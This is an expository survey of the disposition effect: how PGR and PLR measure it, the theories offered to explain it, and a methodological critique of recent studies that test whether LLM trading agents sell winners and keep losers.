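Suppose an investor holds ten winners and ten losers, and sells three of the winners and one of the losers. Her proportion of gains realized (PGR) is 0.30 and her proportion of losses realized (PLR) is 0.10. Some researchers report the difference, here 0.20, and others the ratio, here 3. A difference of 0 or a ratio of 1 means there is no disposition effect, because the investor sells winners and losers at the same rate. A ratio of 0.5 means she sells losers at twice the rate of winners.

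Counting sales alone can't measure the disposition effect, because the counts also depend on how the market has done. After a good year, an investor may hold sixteen winners and four losers. If she sells a quarter of each, four of her five sales are gains, but she shows no disposition effect because her proportion of gains realized (PGR) and proportion of losses realized (PLR) are both 0.25.

Odean found a PGR of 0.148 and a PLR of 0.098, a difference of 0.05 and a ratio of about 1.5. The ratio is better for comparing studies, because both proportions, and so the difference between them, fall when investors hold more stocks. If the investor above had thirty winners and thirty losers and still sold three and one, the difference would drop from 0.20 to 0.07, while the ratio would stay at 3. De Winne, Palan and Luong (2026), in *Retail Investors' Disposition Effect and Order Choices*, prefer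 the ratio for this reason. However, a single sale can change the ratio a lot when an investor rarely sells losers, and the ratio is undefined if she never does.

Several sensible motives for selling winners fit Odean's data badly. If investors had sold winners because they knew something about the shares, those winners should have gone on to do worse than the losers they kept, but they returned 3.4 percentage points more over the following year. Taxes favour selling losers, because a realised loss reduces the tax on other gains, yet PLR exceeded PGR only in December. The effect also remained strong when Odean counted only sales of an investor's entire holding in a share, which investors would rarely make just to trim a winner that had grown too large a part of their portfolio.

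### A market where keeping losers is an error

It is hard to tell whether any particular sale of real shares was a mistake. In *The disposition effect in securities trading*, Weber and Camerer (1998) therefore built an artificial market where 103 German students traded six risky assets over 14 periods. Some assets were more likely to rise than others, and the students had to infer which from the prices.

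A simplified version shows what the students should have inferred. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be good, rising 60% of the time, or bad, rising 40% of the time. After three falls in a row, the chance that it is bad is 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³), or 77%, and the chance that it rises next is about 45%. After three rises, the chance of another is about 55%. A falling price is evidence against the asset, so a good trader sells losers and keeps winners, and her PLR is higher than her PGR. A trader who sells winners and losers at equal rates shows no disposition effect but is still ignoring useful information. The students did worse than that, selling winners while keeping losers.

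Weber and Camerer also tried a condition in which the experimenters automatically sold every holding each period, so a student who wanted to keep an asset had to buy it again. This greatly reduced the disposition effect, although the prices and what students could infer from them were unchanged. A student who expected a losing asset to recover had as much reason to buy it back as to keep it. This suggests that many students disliked selling their losers but did not particularly want to own them. Alternatively, having to buy an asset again may have made them think harder about its prospects.

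Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy (2017) let investors decide in advance whether, and at what price, the system would sell an asset for them. The disposition effect shrank when these instructions were binding, but not when the system only reminded investors of their plans and left the final decision to them. Some people evidently plan to sell a losing asset at a certain price and then don't follow through.

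### Does loss aversion explain the effect?

The best-known explanation comes from prospect theory, with the purchase price as the reference point. Say an investor bought a share at $100, and it now trades at $120 and is equally likely to rise or fall by $20 next. With Tversky and Kahneman's curvature of 0.88 and no probability weighting, selling has a value of 20^0.88 = 14.0. Keeping the share gives her an even chance of a $40 gain or nothing, which has a value of 0.5 × 40^0.88 = 12.8, so she sells. If the share has fallen to $80, their loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 makes the value of selling −2.25 × 14.0 = −31.4 and the value of keeping it −2.25 × 12.8 = −28.9, so she keeps it.

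The curvature of the value function alone produces this disposition effect. Loss aversion plays no part because its coefficient, λ, cancels out of her choice after a loss, as it did for the gambler at the slot machine, and does not enter her choice after a gain.

More seriously for the argument, Barberis and Xiong found that this investor would never have bought the share, because at $100 it offered an even chance of gaining or losing $20, which the investor values at 0.5 × 14.0 − 0.5 × 31.4 = −8.7. A loss-averse investor buys only shares whose possible gains are clearly larger than their possible losses, and with such shares the argument often reverses.

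In their example, a share costs $40 and in each of two periods either rises by 25% or falls by 15%, with equal chances. The investor has $40 of her own, can borrow more, and judges her total profit only at the end. She first buys 4 shares. If the price rises, she is $39.90 ahead and increases her holding to 5.05 shares, about the most she can hold and still finish slightly ahead if the price then falls. Her value function is nearly straight over gains, so she is willing to risk her profits on a share with a good average return, as long as she doesn't end with a loss. If the price falls in the first period, she is $24.30 behind and cuts her holding to 3.06 shares, just enough to finish slightly ahead if the price recovers. Winning back $24.30 takes fewer shares than putting $39.90 at risk, so she sells after a loss and buys after a gain.

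To see how common this reversal is, Barberis and Xiong simulated 10,000 such investors, each with four shares, and applied Odean's measure to their trades. The table gives PGR and then PLR for some of the returns and trading frequencies they tried.

| Expected return per year | 2 trading periods a year | 4 periods | 12 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Buys nothing | 0.70 / 0.25 | 0.58 / 0.47 |
| 8% | Buys nothing | 0.70 / 0.25 | 0.47 / 0.60 |
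| 10% | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.70 | 0.36 / 0.69 |
| 12% | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.28 / 0.77 | 0.40 / 0.66 |

In the full set of simulations, investors bought shares under 33 combinations of expected return and trading frequency, and PLR was higher than PGR in 22 of them. The disposition effect appeared mainly when the expected return was low and the investor could trade often. An investor who can trade often is willing to buy a share that is only slightly attractive, and she prefers to take her profits on such a share.

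Loss aversion affects the disposition effect only indirectly in this model. As λ falls towards 1, the effect becomes less likely, because a less loss-averse investor borrows more to buy shares at the start and has to sell some after a price fall to avoid losing more than she has. Most of the language models in the June 2026 gambling tests had a λ close to 1, so by this reasoning loss aversion is unlikely to cause the effect in them. Stronger curvature, meaning a lower exponent, makes the effect more likely, and in the two-period example the effect appears once the exponent drops below 0.77.

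The objection applies only to investors who chose their own shares. Barberis and Xiong point out that some earlier models are about when an investor will sell an asset she already owns. Experiments that give participants a ready-made portfolio also leave out the decision to buy. These participants never had to find the shares attractive, so the simple argument about curvature still holds for them. The same person or agent could therefore show a disposition effect with an assigned portfolio but not with a self-chosen one.

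### Satisfaction from selling at a gain

Barberis and Xiong propose that investors care about gains and losses when they realise them, as Shefrin and Statman had suggested. They changed the two-period model so that the investor values the gain or loss on each sale separately instead of the total at the end. At an expected return of 9%, she now buys 3.4 shares, cuts her holding to 2.6 after a gain and keeps all 3.4 after a loss. Because of diminishing sensitivity, two small gains feel better than one large gain of the same total, and two small losses feel worse than one large loss. She therefore sells some shares early to split her profit into two gains, and puts off selling losers. The model still does not always produce the disposition effect, since at expected returns of 12% and 13% she again buys more after a gain.

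*Realization Utility* (Barberis and Xiong, 2008) presents a separate model with neither curvature nor loss aversion. Its investor thinks of her investing history as a series of episodes, such as "I bought IBM at $80 and sold it at $100", and gets satisfaction equal to the profit when she closes one. She also discounts future satisfaction. Suppose the discount is 10% a year and she expects her shares, on average, to stay at their current price. Selling a share that is $20 up gives her satisfaction of 20 today, but selling it next year is worth only 18 to her now, so she sells. Selling a share that is $20 down gives her −20 today but only −18 if she waits a year, so she holds it. She therefore shows a strong disposition effect even though she gives gains and losses equal weight.

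In the full model, which includes trading costs, the investor sells only when the price has risen some way above what she paid, and sells at a loss only if she suddenly needs the money. Automatic selling should weaken the disposition effect in such an investor, because once the experimenter has sold her shares, she can no longer put off taking the loss. This fits Weber and Camerer's result well.

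Market records fit the model in *Realization Utility* less well. Ben-David and Hirshleifer (2011) found in *Are Investors Really Reluctant to Realize their Losses?* that the chance of selling a share is V-shaped, rising with the size of the profit or loss. Among shares held only briefly, investors were much more likely to sell big losers than small ones. The paper also found little sign of a jump in selling as a share moved from a small loss to a small profit. The missing jump does not rule out the model, because its investor waits for a larger profit before selling. The sales of big losers are harder to reconcile with it, unless investors sold for some reason other than satisfaction, such as a changed opinion of the share.

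### Mistaken expectations

An investor may also keep losers because she thinks they will recover and sell winners because she thinks they will fall back. This belief in mean reversion can produce the disposition effect without any special attitude to losses. Jiao (2013), in *Belief in Mean Reversion and the Disposition Effect*, gave people hypothetical assets, showed them price charts, and measured their attitudes to risk and their expectations. In this study, 61% of participants showed a significant disposition effect, and belief in mean reversion alone explained 17% of the variation between participants. In the published version, Jiao (2017) reports that expectations, especially about losing assets, helped to explain who showed the effect, while prospect theory's risk attitudes did not.

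The belief that losing assets will recover is correct in some markets. Guenther and Lordan (2023), in *When the disposition effect proves to be rational*, tested 193 professional traders with assets whose prices tended to revert and assets whose prices did not. Telling the traders about the disposition effect reduced it. This can help when prices don't revert, but it can cost traders money when prices do, because losing assets then tend to recover. Price reversion doesn't justify the choices of Odean's investors, since the winners they sold went on to do well.

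A related mistake is to learn too little from a price change. *Irrational beliefs may drive the disposition effect* (2025) studied this in 237 finance professionals. Each began with an asset worth €16 that would rise or fall by €8 in each of two periods. The asset was either good, with a 75% chance of rising each time, or bad, with a 25% chance. If the two types are equally likely initially, one rise lifts the chance of a second to 62.5%, and one fall lowers the chance of a rise to 37.5%. The asset's expected final value is then €26 after a rise and €6 after a fall, and the experimenters offered to buy it for those amounts.

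Someone who learned nothing from the first move would still put the chance of a rise at 50%. She would value the asset at €24 after a rise, so she would sell it for €26, but she would value it at €8 after a fall and refuse to sell it for €6. She would show a perfect disposition effect without disliking losses at all. DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly changed its estimates after a loss in the reversal game, and an agent like that could show the effect for the same reason.

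In the experiment, 34% of the professionals sold after a rise and kept the asset after a fall. That is not far above the 25% expected if they had tossed a coin for each answer. The offers were also fair, so a well-informed person with no strong attitude to risk could have answered either way. The separate questions about expectations are more informative, and *Irrational beliefs may drive the disposition effect* concludes from them that the professionals adjusted their estimates too little. The prospect-theory explanation requires people to be risk averse after a gain and risk seeking after a loss, but only 19% of those who showed the effect fit that description.

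### Price targets and limit orders

Some investors choose a selling price when they buy a share. For example, an investor might buy 20 different shares at $50 each because she thinks each is worth $55, and plan to sell at that price. Ten rise to $55 and ten fall to $45. She sells all the winners and none of the losers, so her PGR is 1 and her PLR is 0. If she is right about what the shares are worth, the losers are now better bargains than when she bought them. If she is making a mistake, it is keeping the $55 estimate when the fall should have lowered it.

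Limit orders, which are instructions to sell only at a stated price or better, create a further problem for Odean's measure because it records which orders were filled, not which shares the investor was willing to sell. If she places a limit order slightly above the current price on every share she owns, winners and losers alike, the shares that rise will be sold. The ones that fall will stay in her account, and Odean's method will count many of them as losses she chose not to realise. Market orders avoid this problem because they execute at once at the best available price.

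Linnainmaa (2010), in *Do Limit Orders Alter Inferences about Investor Performance and Behavior?*, examined the trading records of all individual investors in Finland and found that limit orders could explain a large part of the measured disposition effect. Linnainmaa also considered whether the effect might instead lead investors to use limit orders, and found no sign that it does.

De Winne and colleagues disagree on that last point. They had 217 students in Graz trade five simulated shares in two rounds, one with only market orders and one with both market and limit orders. Most students who showed a weak disposition effect in the market-order round also showed a weak one when they could use limit orders, so De Winne and colleagues consider the usual measure biased but still informative. They also studied accounts at a Belgian online broker from 2003 to 2021. Investors with a strong disposition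 effect more often set the selling price of a losing share at or above what they had paid for it, and set it further above the market price. Part of what looks like an artefact of limit orders may therefore be the disposition effect itself, since an order to sell a $45 share for no less than $50 is one way of refusing to take the loss.

### Telling the causes apart

Because PGR and PLR describe only what an investor sold, separating the causes requires a change to the experiment or a second measurement.

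| Test | What points to a dislike of selling at a loss | What points to another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Show two agents the same price history, ending at $50, but tell one that it paid $40 and the other that it paid $60 | The agent that paid $40 sells more readily | Both sell equally readily, so the price history or a fixed plan drives the sales |
| Sell every holding each period and let the agent buy it back | The effect shrinks | The agent buys its losers back, because it expects them to recover |
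| Ask for the chance of a rise before each decision | The agent keeps losers even when it expects no more from them than from winners | The effect disappears among assets with equal forecasts |
| Allow only market orders | The effect remains | The effect disappears, so limit orders produced it |

The first test is the cleanest because the price an agent paid doesn't predict where the price will go next. It also suits language models, since an experimenter can change the purchase price in the prompt and keep everything else the same. It can't separate curvature from satisfaction at the moment of sale, because both depend on the purchase price. Automatic selling helps separate them, but the results are harder to interpret if the agent rarely acts, because an agent that tends to leave its account unchanged will also fail to buy back what was sold.

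All of these comparisons need more data than one might expect. In the first example of this section, the investor sold three winners and one loser. Someone who picked four of the same twenty shares at random would sell at least three winners 29% of the time, so a single day like that is hardly evidence of anything. The number of decisions needed in each group, for winners and for losers, is roughly

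n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true selling rates. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% limit on false alarms. Rates of 30% and 10% require about 60 decisions in each group, and Odean's 14.8% and 9.8% require about 670. To tell a selling rate of 24% from one of 20%, a researcher needs about 1,700.

Those decisions also have to be independent, but an agent's decisions within one run usually aren't, because it sees the same prices and its own earlier trades each time. If each run supplies ten decisions per group and any two of them have a correlation of 0.1, the number of decisions needed rises by a factor of 1.9, to about 3,200, which takes 320 runs.

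## Evidence on the disposition effect in agents that trade

Published results differ on whether language model agents show a disposition effect. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) reports a strong effect in simulated markets, and *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2025) found one in single decisions to buy or sell. *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters* (Yee and Koh, 2026) describes the effect as close to zero. *Too Smart to be Human* (Garcia, 2026) reports the reverse, with agents selling losers as if they followed a rule to sell once a loss reaches a set size (a stop-loss rule).

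| Study | Models | Task | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and Sui | 14, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 | Trade one share with other agents for 20 rounds | About 65,000 decisions | A paper gain raises the chance of net selling by 1.6 to 5.0 percentage points |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Buy or sell once | 400 decisions per model | Mostly sell at a gain and buy at a loss |
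| Yee and Koh | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Make one portfolio choice | 600 answers per model | "Disposition ratio" of 0.06, or 0.21 with a loss-averse persona |
| Garcia | GPT-4.1 mini for trading decisions | Trade four shares for 252 days | 3,859 trades | Sell losers early |

The first three studies all included GPT-4o, so differences between models can't be the whole explanation. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

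### A market where most gains are overpriced shares

Ouyang and Sui adapted a market that the economist Vernon Smith and colleagues designed in 1988 to study price bubbles. Each agent starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earns 5% per round. Each share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, an average of 0.7, and after round 20 the experimenters redeem every share for 14. A share is worth 14 throughout because the average dividend is 5% of 14, which matches the return on cash. The prompt includes this value and an instruction to maximise final cash.

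In every round, the agents name prices at which they would buy or sell, and a program picks the price at which the most shares change hands. Some markets contain 20 copies of one model, and others contain 12 copies each of two models. The agents also forecast the price up to ten rounds ahead and keep notes for themselves from one round to the next.

An agent counts as a net seller if its sell orders exceed its buy orders. It has a paper gain if the last price was above the average price it paid. This measure includes unfilled orders, so it avoids the problem that limit orders create for PGR and PLR. But it also counts an offer to sell at 30 when the price is 15, which shows little willingness to sell.

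The table shows how many percentage points a paper gain added to the chance of net selling.

| Comparison | Without forecasts | Adjusted for the agent's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent at different times | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| The same, also adjusted for the average of each round and each market | 3.9 | 3.3 |

Ouyang and Sui conclude that the purchase price influences agents separately from their expectations, as it does human investors. But the first four shares have no purchase price, so Ouyang and Sui assigned them a price of 14, which is also what a share is worth. An agent that has never bought a share therefore has a paper gain exactly when the market price is above what a share is worth. At a price of 17, it should sell even if the purchase price doesn't influence it, because a share's dividends and final redemption are worth only 14.

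Later purchases change the average cost but don't remove the problem. An agent that pays more than 14 for extra shares has an average cost above 14, so it can have a gain only when the shares are overpriced. Only an agent that bought below 14 can have a gain on a share worth keeping. Since the average price rose above 14 in the early rounds, most gains were probably on overpriced shares.

The adjustments in the table only partly deal with this. Suppose the price peaks at 25 in round 5 of one market and in round 15 of another. The averages for each round and each market don't show which market was overpriced at a given moment. An agent that sells at 25 regardless of what it paid will still seem to be reacting to its gain.

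Adjusting for price forecasts helps more, but it doesn't account for the whole reason to sell. An agent that expects the price to stay at 20 earns 0.7 per round on a share, a return of 3.5%, while cash earns 5%. At a price of 14, the share and cash both earn 5%. The agent therefore has a reason to sell at 20 even though it forecasts no fall in the price.

The forecasts give some information about causes. They rose after recent price increases, so agents did not generally believe that shares that have gained will fall back. But the drop from 5.0 to 1.6 points suggests that agents with a paper gain expected less from the share than agents without one, as they should when it is already overpriced.

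A convincing test would compare agents in the same market and the same round. Suppose the price is 17. One agent has never traded, so its cost per share is 14 and it has a gain of 3 per share. Another bought four more shares at 22, so its average cost is 18 and it has a loss of 1 per share. Each share is worth 14, so both agents should sell at 17. If the first sells more readily, the purchase price is a likely reason, unless the second is more optimistic, which its forecasts would show. To make this comparison, a regression must adjust separately for every round of every market, and Ouyang and Sui's regressions don't.

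It is also unclear how many of the 14 models show the effect. Ouyang and Sui write that all of them do, but their estimates pool the models. Prices typically differed from 14 by only about 0.03 in the DeepSeek-V3 markets and about 0.2 in the Llama 3.3 70B markets. If the price never rises above 14, an agent that paid 14 never has a gain, so these markets can provide little evidence of how the models react to gains. Most of the evidence must come from models that produced bubbles, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, whose prices typically differed from 14 by more than 10. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), which used a similar market with a known share value, found prices close to that value and only a slight tendency towards bubbles.

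The estimates are also less precise than they would be with 65,000 independent decisions. The decisions come from roughly 160 markets, judging by the number of market rounds in another of Ouyang and Sui's analyses. Agents in the same market see the same prices, and many are copies of the same model, so their decisions are far from independent. Ouyang and Sui account for repeated decisions by one agent, but not for this overlap between agents. The 1.6-point estimate is only just statistically significant, and might not be if the analysis accounted for the overlap.

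### What loss-averse prompts did to bubbles

Ouyang and Sui also changed the prompts of all agents in a market to encourage or discourage a particular habit. They give no unit for the results, but the numbers appear to be average prices.

| Habit in the prompt | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| None (normal prompt) | 16.96 | 16.96 |
| Loss aversion | 14.09 | 16.80 |
| Disposition effect | 15.22 | 16.45 |
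| Following price trends | 22.28 | 15.44 |

Encouraging loss aversion removed almost the whole bubble, lowering the average price from about 3 above the share's value to 0.09 above it. Discouraging it made no clear difference. Ouyang and Sui emphasise that encouraging biases makes bubbles worse, but that was true of trend following, while encouraging loss aversion had the opposite effect. A simple explanation is that an agent worried about losses won't pay 17 for a share it can eventually redeem for only 14.

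Prompting agents to show the disposition effect also seems to have lowered prices, although the change was small enough to be due to chance. A fall makes sense because agents that sell whenever they have a gain will push an inflated price back towards 14. Selling winners can therefore be both profitable and stabilising in this market. These results show that the agents followed the special prompts, but not how loss averse they were without them.

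The agents' notes are no clearer on this point. Ouyang and Sui had DeepSeek rate the notes from 0 to 1 for signs of 20 habits. When the price was above 14, ratings for the disposition effect were 0.06 higher in the agents' reflections and 0.02 higher in their plans. Ratings for loss aversion were 0.04 lower in the reflections and unchanged in the plans. But the rating instructions assign 0.5 for wanting to lock in a profit, which is sensible when a share is overpriced.

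### A choice between buying and selling

Hashimoto and colleagues studied single decisions, which makes their experiment easier to interpret. They told the model that it had bought ten shares at 300 and had 30,000 in cash. The prompt also gave the current price, the paper gain or loss, and the highest and lowest prices so far. They drew the current price at random, from 300 to about 495 for gains and from about 182 to 300 for losses.

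In half of the situations, the current price is also a record high or low. In the other half, the share has fallen back from an earlier high or recovered from an earlier low. Hashimoto and colleagues ran each situation 100 times per model.

| Situation | GPT-4o: sales out of 100 | Qwen2.5-7B: sales out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, price at a record high | 97 | 86 |
| Gain, price below an earlier high | 85 | 87 |
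| Loss, price at a record low | 10 | 7 |
| Loss, price above an earlier low | 13 | 20 |

Llama 3.1 8B behaved similarly. It sold 84 times when it had a gain but the price was below an earlier high, 26 times when the price was at a record low, and 35 times when the price had recovered from a record low.

These differences are much larger than the 5 percentage points between PGR and PLR in Odean's records of human investors, partly because the models had to buy or sell and could not hold. Suppose an agent with a free choice would hold 90% of the time. With a gain, it would sell 8% of the time and buy 2%, and with a loss it would do the reverse. Its PGR would be 8% and its PLR 2%. If it had to choose between buying and selling and kept the same proportions, it would sell 80% of the time with a gain and 20% with a loss, so the gap would grow from 6 percentage points to 60.

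The purchase price was also 300 in every run, so the models had a gain exactly when the price had risen. A model that simply buys low and sells high, or one that rebalances, would give the same answers whatever it had paid for the shares. The shares initially make up one eleventh of the portfolio, and restoring that proportion would mean selling about 2.3 shares if the price rose to 400 and buying about 4.5 if it fell to 200. The prompt even includes an instruction to keep the portfolio balanced. But if the models had interpreted this as half cash and half shares, they would have bought in every situation, and they did not.

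Comparing record and non-record prices avoids part of this problem, because the purchase price and the range of current prices stay the same. When a share was at a gain, GPT-4o sold less often if the price had previously been higher, 85 times instead of 97, a difference unlikely to be chance. Hashimoto and colleagues interpret the earlier high as a second reference point, so that the share is above its purchase price but below its peak. Qwen showed no such change. All three models sold more often when a losing share had recovered from a low, but only Qwen's increase, from 7 to 20, is clearly more than chance.

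A change in expectations could have the same effect as a second reference point, because a share that has dropped from its peak may look like a bargain and one at a record high may look expensive. Hashimoto and colleagues call the whole pattern loss aversion, but selling at gains and buying at losses is closer to caution about gains and risk seeking about losses, which the loss aversion parameter λ alone doesn't produce.

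Hashimoto and colleagues also put up to five Llama agents into a simulated market of 1,000 traders, where the others followed fixed rules. In one run, the Llama agents placed 2,023 buy orders and 2,049 sell orders overall, but 102 buy orders and 291 sell orders at record highs. The researchers suggest that such selling helps explain why real shares near their record highs tend to earn less afterwards. With five Llama agents, the simulated market showed this pattern on average, but the results varied so much between the five runs that it could easily be chance.

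### A disposition ratio of 0.06

Yee and Koh's result looks like the strongest evidence that models lack a disposition effect. They gave each model six persona prompts and ran each persona 100 times per experiment. The "disposition ratio" was 0.06 with a persona that decides by expected values and 0.21 with one that wants to protect its capital and finds losses particularly painful. They compare these numbers with 1.60 for people and conclude that models fall about 87% short of the human effect even with the right persona.

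The comparison is valid only if both numbers are on the same scale, and they almost certainly aren't. In the appendix, Yee and Koh define the human figure as PGR divided by PLR, and their sample-size calculation treats 1.0 as no bias. On that scale, 0.06 would be an extreme reverse disposition effect, not a weak one. They don't give the formula they used for the models.

| If the models' figure is | No effect would be | 0.06 would mean | 0.21 would mean |
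|---|---|---|---|
| PGR divided by PLR | 1 | Sells losers about 17 times as readily as winners | Sells losers about 5 times as readily |
| PGR minus PLR | 0 | A small disposition effect | A large disposition effect |
| The share of agents that sell a winner when they must sell either a winner or a loser | 0.5 | 94% sell the loser | 79% sell the loser |

The second reading best fits the paper's description of the effect as near zero. On that reading, the right human comparison is Odean's difference of 0.05. The models would then be about as biased as his investors even with the rational persona, and about four times as biased with the loss-averse persona. The same numbers therefore support opposite conclusions depending on the formula, which is missing.

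The figures also vary a lot between models. With the rational persona, they were 0.00 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.06 for both GPT-4o models and 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yee and Koh consider this measure unreliable because it gave inconsistent results across two halves of their data.

Yee and Koh's measurements of λ are easier to interpret. In coin flips with a possible loss of $100, λ rose from 1.12 with the rational persona to 3.00 with the loss-averse one. They present these as overall results, but both values are identical to their figures for GPT-4o mini. The change was smaller for the other models: from 1.18 to 2.85 for GPT-4o, from 1.46 to 2.10 for Claude and from 1.90 to 2.60 for Gemini. The values with the rational persona don't show how the models behave without instructions, since that persona tells them to use expected values.

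Yee and Koh also found a correlation of 0.42 between λ and the disposition measure, which they take as a sign that a single trait underlies both. But they calculated it across all personas and models together. A persona that makes a model both refuse bets and hold on to losing positions will produce a correlation even if the two behaviors are unrelated among agents with the same persona.

The effect sizes in their results allow a rough check. The loss-averse persona raised λ by 1.82 standard deviations and the disposition measure by 0.88. Suppose one sixth of the agents have this persona, the other five personas don't differ from one another, and the two measures are unrelated within each persona. The correlation across all agents would then be

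r = (1/6 × 5/6 × 1.82 × 0.88) / √[(1 + 1/6 × 5/6 × 1.82²) × (1 + 1/6 × 5/6 × 0.88²)] ≈ 0.17

One persona can therefore account for much of the 0.42 correlation, and differences between the other personas and between models could account for more. The runs also shared no memory, so unless Yee and Koh linked them in some other way, an agent in the betting experiment and its counterpart in the portfolio experiment had only a model and a persona in common. The correlation would then reflect differences between personas and models, not between individual agents.

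Some of their additional tests are more informative because they give the model a good reason to sell one of the assets. In one, the model has to sell either an asset that has fallen from $100 to $85 or one that has risen from $100 to $115. Both have the same expected return, but selling the loser saves 45 cents per share in tax. In another, the winner has lost a major contract and missed its earnings forecast, so the model should sell it. Across ten such scenarios, the models chose correctly and gave the right reason between 65% (Claude) and 88% (GPT-4o mini) of the time. Most of the time, they could evidently follow a good reason to sell either the winner or the loser, but these tests don't show which they sell when there is no such reason.

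### Agents that sell their losers

Garcia's slides report that agents "behave as if running an internal stop-loss strategy" and present this as evidence that the agents have no loss aversion and are more rational than people. The slides give the number of trades, 3,859, but not the rates at which agents sold winners and losers, so readers can't tell how strong the tendency was.

*Online Appendix 1*, an unsigned technical document, evidently describes the same experiment. Its 96 agents have six personas, from a follower of social media trends to a buyer of stable dividend shares. They trade simulated shares in Apple, Nvidia and two volatile "meme stocks", AMC and GameStop. GPT-4o mini decides which shares to research, and GPT-4.1 mini decides whether to buy, sell or hold. Partway through, two thirds of the agents learn that the meme stocks have gone viral. According to Garcia, this made no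 difference to how they sold winners and losers.

Prices in the experiment follow a random path with the same slight upward drift for all four shares, so a past fall doesn't help predict the next price change. Selling a loser to buy another share brings no higher average return and incurs a fee, so the agents' behaviour isn't especially rational. It is also hard to attribute to their own preferences, because the prompt includes signals about recent price momentum, some of them labelled weak, medium or strong. A share that has dropped since purchase will often have a negative signal, and an agent that follows these signals will sell it without considering the purchase price.

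The price formula may also have left the agents holding mostly losing stocks. AMC's price moves by about 8% a day. In the standard version of the formula, the average AMC price rises by about 8% over 252 days, but the median falls by about half, because a few very large gains pull up the average. Most agents that held AMC for long would then have a loss. PGR and PLR divide the number of sales at a gain or loss by the number of winners or losers held. If Garcia only counted the sales, most would be at a loss even if agents sold at random. The appendix lists only one random seed, so all the agents probably traded on the same four price paths, which would make the 3,859 trades much weaker evidence than the same number of independent trades.

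An agent that shows a stop-loss pattern may still be loss-averse, since the loss-averse investor in Barberis and Xiong's model also cut her holding after a loss. Selling losers can also come from the software around the language model. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) describes trading agents that had preset stops on almost all their positions, with a separate program carrying out the stops.

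### Staying with a trading style after losses

*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* also reports loss aversion, but that loss aversion came from the prompt and concerns whether agents stick to a trading style, so it does not clearly support Ouyang and Sui.

The researchers created 32 agents per model. Half had a prompt describing a loss-averse investor's beliefs and tendencies, and the other half had a neutral version. The researchers varied three other traits in the same way, along with the starting trading style, which relied on either price trends or company accounts. Every combination occurred once. The agents traded five real US shares at 2024 prices and decided every ten trading days whether to keep their current style.

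In a random pairing of one agent prompted to be loss averse and one neutral agent, the loss-averse agent had the higher loss-aversion score 84% of the time for GPT-4o mini, 79% for Gemini and Qwen, and 76% for DeepSeek. This measures how well the models followed an assigned trait, not whether they are loss averse without the prompt. The result isn't trivial, because the other traits had much less effect. For example, a tendency to follow the crowd made a clear difference only in Qwen.

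In a further run with GPT-4o mini, the researchers left out the traits and divided the agents into two groups at random. The groups' scores did not differ, which the researchers regard as support for their method. But two random groups should have similar scores whether all of the agents are loss averse or none are. Finding a bias that doesn't come from the prompt would require comparing the scores of agents without traits to those of a simulated trader known to have no bias.

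The score has little to do with losses. It equals the drop in an agent's return from the previous ten days if the agent keeps its style despite the drop, and zero otherwise. An agent that keeps its style therefore scores 5 points when its return slips from +8% to +3%, although it made money in both periods, and zero when its return improves from −5% to −4%, although it lost money in both. An agent could also sell every losing share on the day its price falls and still count as loss averse, as long as it kept its style.

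The experiment could still provide evidence on the disposition effect. The agents chose every day whether to buy, sell or hold each share, and the program stored the prices they had paid. The researchers could use these records to calculate PGR and PLR for the run without traits.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree least when each result is compared with what a trader who ignores the purchase price would do in the same experiment. The table leaves out Yee and Koh because the direction of their result is unclear without the formula.

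| Study | Role in the prompt | What the agent sees about its gains and losses | What a trader who ignores the purchase price might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and Sui | A rational profit maximiser | Its recent trades | Sell when the price is above 14, and so mostly at a gain |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | An investor who explains its reasons and emotions | The purchase price and the paper gain or loss | Sell after a rise and buy after a fall, to rebalance |
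| Garcia | One of six types of investor | Profits and losses from a few past trades | Sell after a fall, because the momentum signal is negative |

In all three cases, this trader would produce the pattern that the researchers found. The same model could therefore sell winners in one experiment and losers in another without the purchase price affecting its decisions in either. The purchase price may still have some influence, and may partly explain the 3.3 percentage point effect that remains in Ouyang and Sui's most thorough comparison.

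The other differences probably affect the size of the results more than their direction. Hashimoto and colleagues' agents had to trade every time. If Garcia's 3,859 trades are all the trades the 96 agents made in 252 days, those agents didn't trade on about five days out of six. The largest effect also comes from the only prompt that definitely states the paper gain or loss on the current holding, tells the model to behave like an investor and includes a question about its emotions. Ouyang and Sui found a much smaller effect with a prompt that calls for a rational trader and doesn't give the average purchase price. Because these features vary together, the studies can't show which of them matters.

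Researchers could easily adapt Hashimoto and colleagues' experiment to vary only the purchase price. They could keep the current price at 350, the record high at 420 and the record low at 280, and set the purchase price at 300 in half of the runs and 400 in the other half. The agent should also be free to hold.

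## What training does to these patterns

Each stage of a language model's training could make it more or less averse to losses. People often use "RL fine-tuning" loosely to mean everything after pretraining, but this includes at least four procedures, which should affect the loss-aversion coefficient λ differently.

| Training | What earns reward | Likely effect on λ |
|---|---|---|
| On human preference ratings | Answers that raters like | Moves towards the λ that raters approve of |
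| On problems with checkable answers | Correct solutions, mostly in mathematics and programming | Moves towards 1, if the model applies its arithmetic to gambles |
| On the decision task itself | Points or money won | Moves towards 1, with some exceptions |
| Towards a chosen utility function | Agreement with the function's choices | Moves towards the value the developer picked |

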